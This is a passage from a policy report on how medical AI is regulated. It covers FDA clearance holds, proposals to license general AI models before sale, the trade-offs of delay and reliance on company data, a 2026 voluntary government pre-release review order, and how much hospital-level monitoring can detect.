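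In its refusal, the FDA said that over several years it had put on hold every 510(k) application it eventually cleared for one type of detection or diagnosis software. Each hold was partly due to weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had a similar product on the market, AuntMinnie reported. The FDA took this as evidence that an earlier clearance doesn't make a company proficient. Harrison.ai replied in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that if every application runs into trouble, the FDA's demands may be the problem.

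The figure fits both explanations. It would help to know how many of the holds led a company to change its software, narrow its claims or report lower accuracy, and how many only produced more paperwork. Harrison.ai has asked for part of this information by requesting that the FDA track how often companies remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback.

A simple calculation also supports the FDA's position. Suppose a fixed share of a company's new products would fail a sound test. By the method used above for Utah's prescribing pilots, one success shows only that this share is below 95%, with 95% confidence. Even nine successes in a row, the number of clearances Harrison.ai has, lower that bound to about 28%. A company may learn from experience, which would make its later products safer than this suggests. But a count of clearances leaves out any applications the company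 withdrew.

### Proposals to approve general models

Three works from 2023 and 2024 consider whether governments should approve general AI models roughly as the FDA approves drugs and devices. They cover models for every purpose, not only medicine.

*Safe before sale* (2023), by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, borrows from the FDA's oversight of class III devices. The developer would have to prove its model is safe before release, and the regulator could inspect the developer's tests and records. The institute proposes one approval for the model and, in high-risk fields, another for each application built on it.

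The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws mainly on drug regulation. AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It wants developers to prove both that a product is safe and that it works. It thinks this kind of review suits finished applications better than the models they are built on.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a regulator's power to make a company test its product, combined with the power to block the product based on the results. They argue that this works for drugs because regulators can identify each product and its maker, know which harms to look for, and can see that the tests took place. The most advanced AI models do not yet meet these conditions well, although Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and other kinds of AI rules could change that.

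### Does approval produce evidence?

Drug companies study their products thoroughly, in part because they can't sell them otherwise. In 1937 a medicine made with an untested solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. AI Now expects that a similar requirement would make AI companies investigate and document their systems. Carpenter and Ezell add that a company that will need approval for its next product has a reason to behave well with the current one.

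Sepsis software supports this argument, because Prenosis had to give the FDA test results and Epic did not. But approval produces only the evidence the regulator demands, which for most AI devices has meant tests of accuracy rather than patient outcomes.

A regulator also loses much of its leverage once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty about generative AI devices before sale in return for closer monitoring carries a similar risk. The agency could keep its leverage by issuing permissions that expire unless the company delivers the monitoring data.

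Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* makes the opposite complaint, that review before sale is insufficient because some AI devices behave unpredictably in ways that only appear in use. That is a good reason to monitor devices after sale, but not to skip testing them beforehand, which can catch many faults before they affect patients.

### A model without an intended use

Researchers know to check a new drug for liver damage and how to measure it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for a model that answers any question. Customers can also alter a model after approval. If a hospital fine-tunes one on its own records, the regulator has to decide whether the result is a new product.

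The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that a regulator should look for faults at the source, because a fault in one model can spread to every product built on it. It points out that the FDA can review a device faster if the agency has already reviewed one of its components. Checking the model itself works for faults that matter in almost any use, such as revealing private training data.

Approving the model works much less well for clinical accuracy. The FDA reviewed Aidoc's software separately for each medical finding, even though the same foundation model was used for all of them. A chatbot's accuracy also depends on the instructions and documents that the device maker adds. Approving the model could still ensure that device makers get good documentation, which European law already requires. Under the FDA's proposed master files, submitting this documentation would be voluntary, and only the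 agency would receive it.

Critics also ask what it would mean to prove a general model safe. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* raises this question and also makes a constitutional objection, that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech may amount to censorship in advance. Both objections are weaker for a system sold for a specific clinical task. A regulator can define an acceptable rate of missed emergencies, and the FDA already decides which medical products companies may sell.

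### Delay and the advantage of large companies

Harrison.ai argues that slow regulation is already harming American patients. It says radiologists in Sydney and London can use software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, while radiologists in the US can't. It also cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033.

The harm from delay depends on whether the product works. If a screening program like Sweden's waited a year to adopt the AI method from the MASAI trial, radiologists would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening per 100,000 women. Doctors would find some of these later, and others might never have caused harm. With the older mammography software, waiting would have saved money and done patients little or no harm. A regulator can't tell the two cases apart without good tests, so the aim should be to make those tests faster.

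Expensive tests also favor large companies. AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that government licensing could become a "competitive moat" around established AI firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges this risk and suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users, and help meeting them. For clinical products, the lighter requirements should come with a limit on the number of patients, because a wrong dose does the same harm whoever made the software.

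Carpenter and Ezell write that approval may work best in an industry with a few large companies, because a regulator can keep track of them all. Policies that help more small developers compete could therefore make approval harder to enforce.

### Relying on the company's own data

Regulators usually judge a product by tests that its maker paid for. AI developers also have reasons to share as little as possible about their models, and few officials can check. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

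Outside experts can have conflicts of interest too. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of the consulting firm McKinsey, which advised the FDA on opioid policy while drug companies were paying it to help them sell opioids.

A regulator can accept a company's data without simply trusting the company. In IDx's trial, for example, an outside contractor controlled the results. AI Now notes that the FDA also analyzes drug companies' data itself and sometimes reaches different conclusions.

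How to fund the regulator is harder to settle. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants mandatory industry fees so that regulators can afford independent experts. AI Now warns that the FDA's fees give companies leverage, because the agency has to account to them for its budget. Congress could reduce that leverage by setting the fees itself and giving companies no say in how the regulator spends the money.

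### Early government access to the most advanced models

The US government already examines some general models before release, but for security risks. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before it goes to selected outside partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models the system covers, and that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The government's AI testing center also has voluntary agreements with developers to look for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). None of this measures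 whether a model gives correct medical advice, so a hospital should not assume that a model that passed has been clinically tested. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only, and reports that the administration has not published the final framework. Just Security argues that open licensing would need authority from Congress, the lack of which stopped Pre-Cert.

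### Hospitals as certifiers

A product that works well in a company's tests may work badly in a particular hospital. RSNA reports that many radiology practices have found AI performs differently than expected on their own patients. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, by FDA officials, argues that repeated local monitoring should be central to the development of health AI.

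The main evidence for local testing is that it has uncovered serious problems, as it did with Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. But the Michigan test was a research project at a large institution, so it doesn't show that an ordinary hospital would find such problems.

Small numbers are one obstacle. Suppose a hospital uses triage software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 2,000 head scans a year, and 1% of the scans show a blocked artery. The table shows how precisely one year of data would measure the software's sensitivity and specificity.

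| Hospitals sharing data | Scans with a blocked artery | Margin for sensitivity, in points | Margin for specificity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | ±13 | ±1.3 |
| 10 | 200 | ±4 | ±0.4 |
| 50 | 1,000 | ±2 | ±0.2 |

A single hospital would soon notice a rise in false alarms, but it would need about seven years of data to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. Pooling data across hospitals solves this only for average sensitivity, which would hardly change if the software failed at one of 50 hospitals. A registry therefore also has to compare hospitals, and group those with similar patients or scanners so that each group has enough cases.

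The American College of Radiology runs a registry of this kind, called Assess-AI, and a program that recognizes radiology practices that use AI safely. It has also drafted standards that it hopes will lead to formal accreditation. Accreditation would show that a practice has procedures for choosing and monitoring AI, but not that any given product is accurate. Pre-Cert had the same limitation, since a company with good procedures can still make a bad product.

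Funding is another obstacle. The college says that radiology practices get no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring AI, and that small ones will have to rely on manufacturers' assurances. Insurers once paid clinics for using mammography software, whether or not it helped. They could instead pay hospitals to check AI and send the results to a registry.

Independent assurance laboratories could run tests that small hospitals can't afford. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that, across industries, outside evaluations have consistently been better than companies' own. But Citeline's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap* reported that these laboratories were not part of the official regulatory process and that the FDA could not oversee them. If companies choose and pay the laboratories, as European device makers do with notified bodies, some laboratories may attract customers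 by being lenient. The FDA already uses accredited outside reviewers for some lower-risk devices. A similar system for assurance laboratories would let the FDA remove those that do poor work.

Hospitals would still need to run a smaller test of the product on their own patients and repeat it after updates. RSNA wants manufacturers to publish a history of every change and keep old versions available, so that a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same scans. It also wants hospitals to be able to report poor performance directly to the FDA, because a company may not see how its product performs alongside other companies' software.
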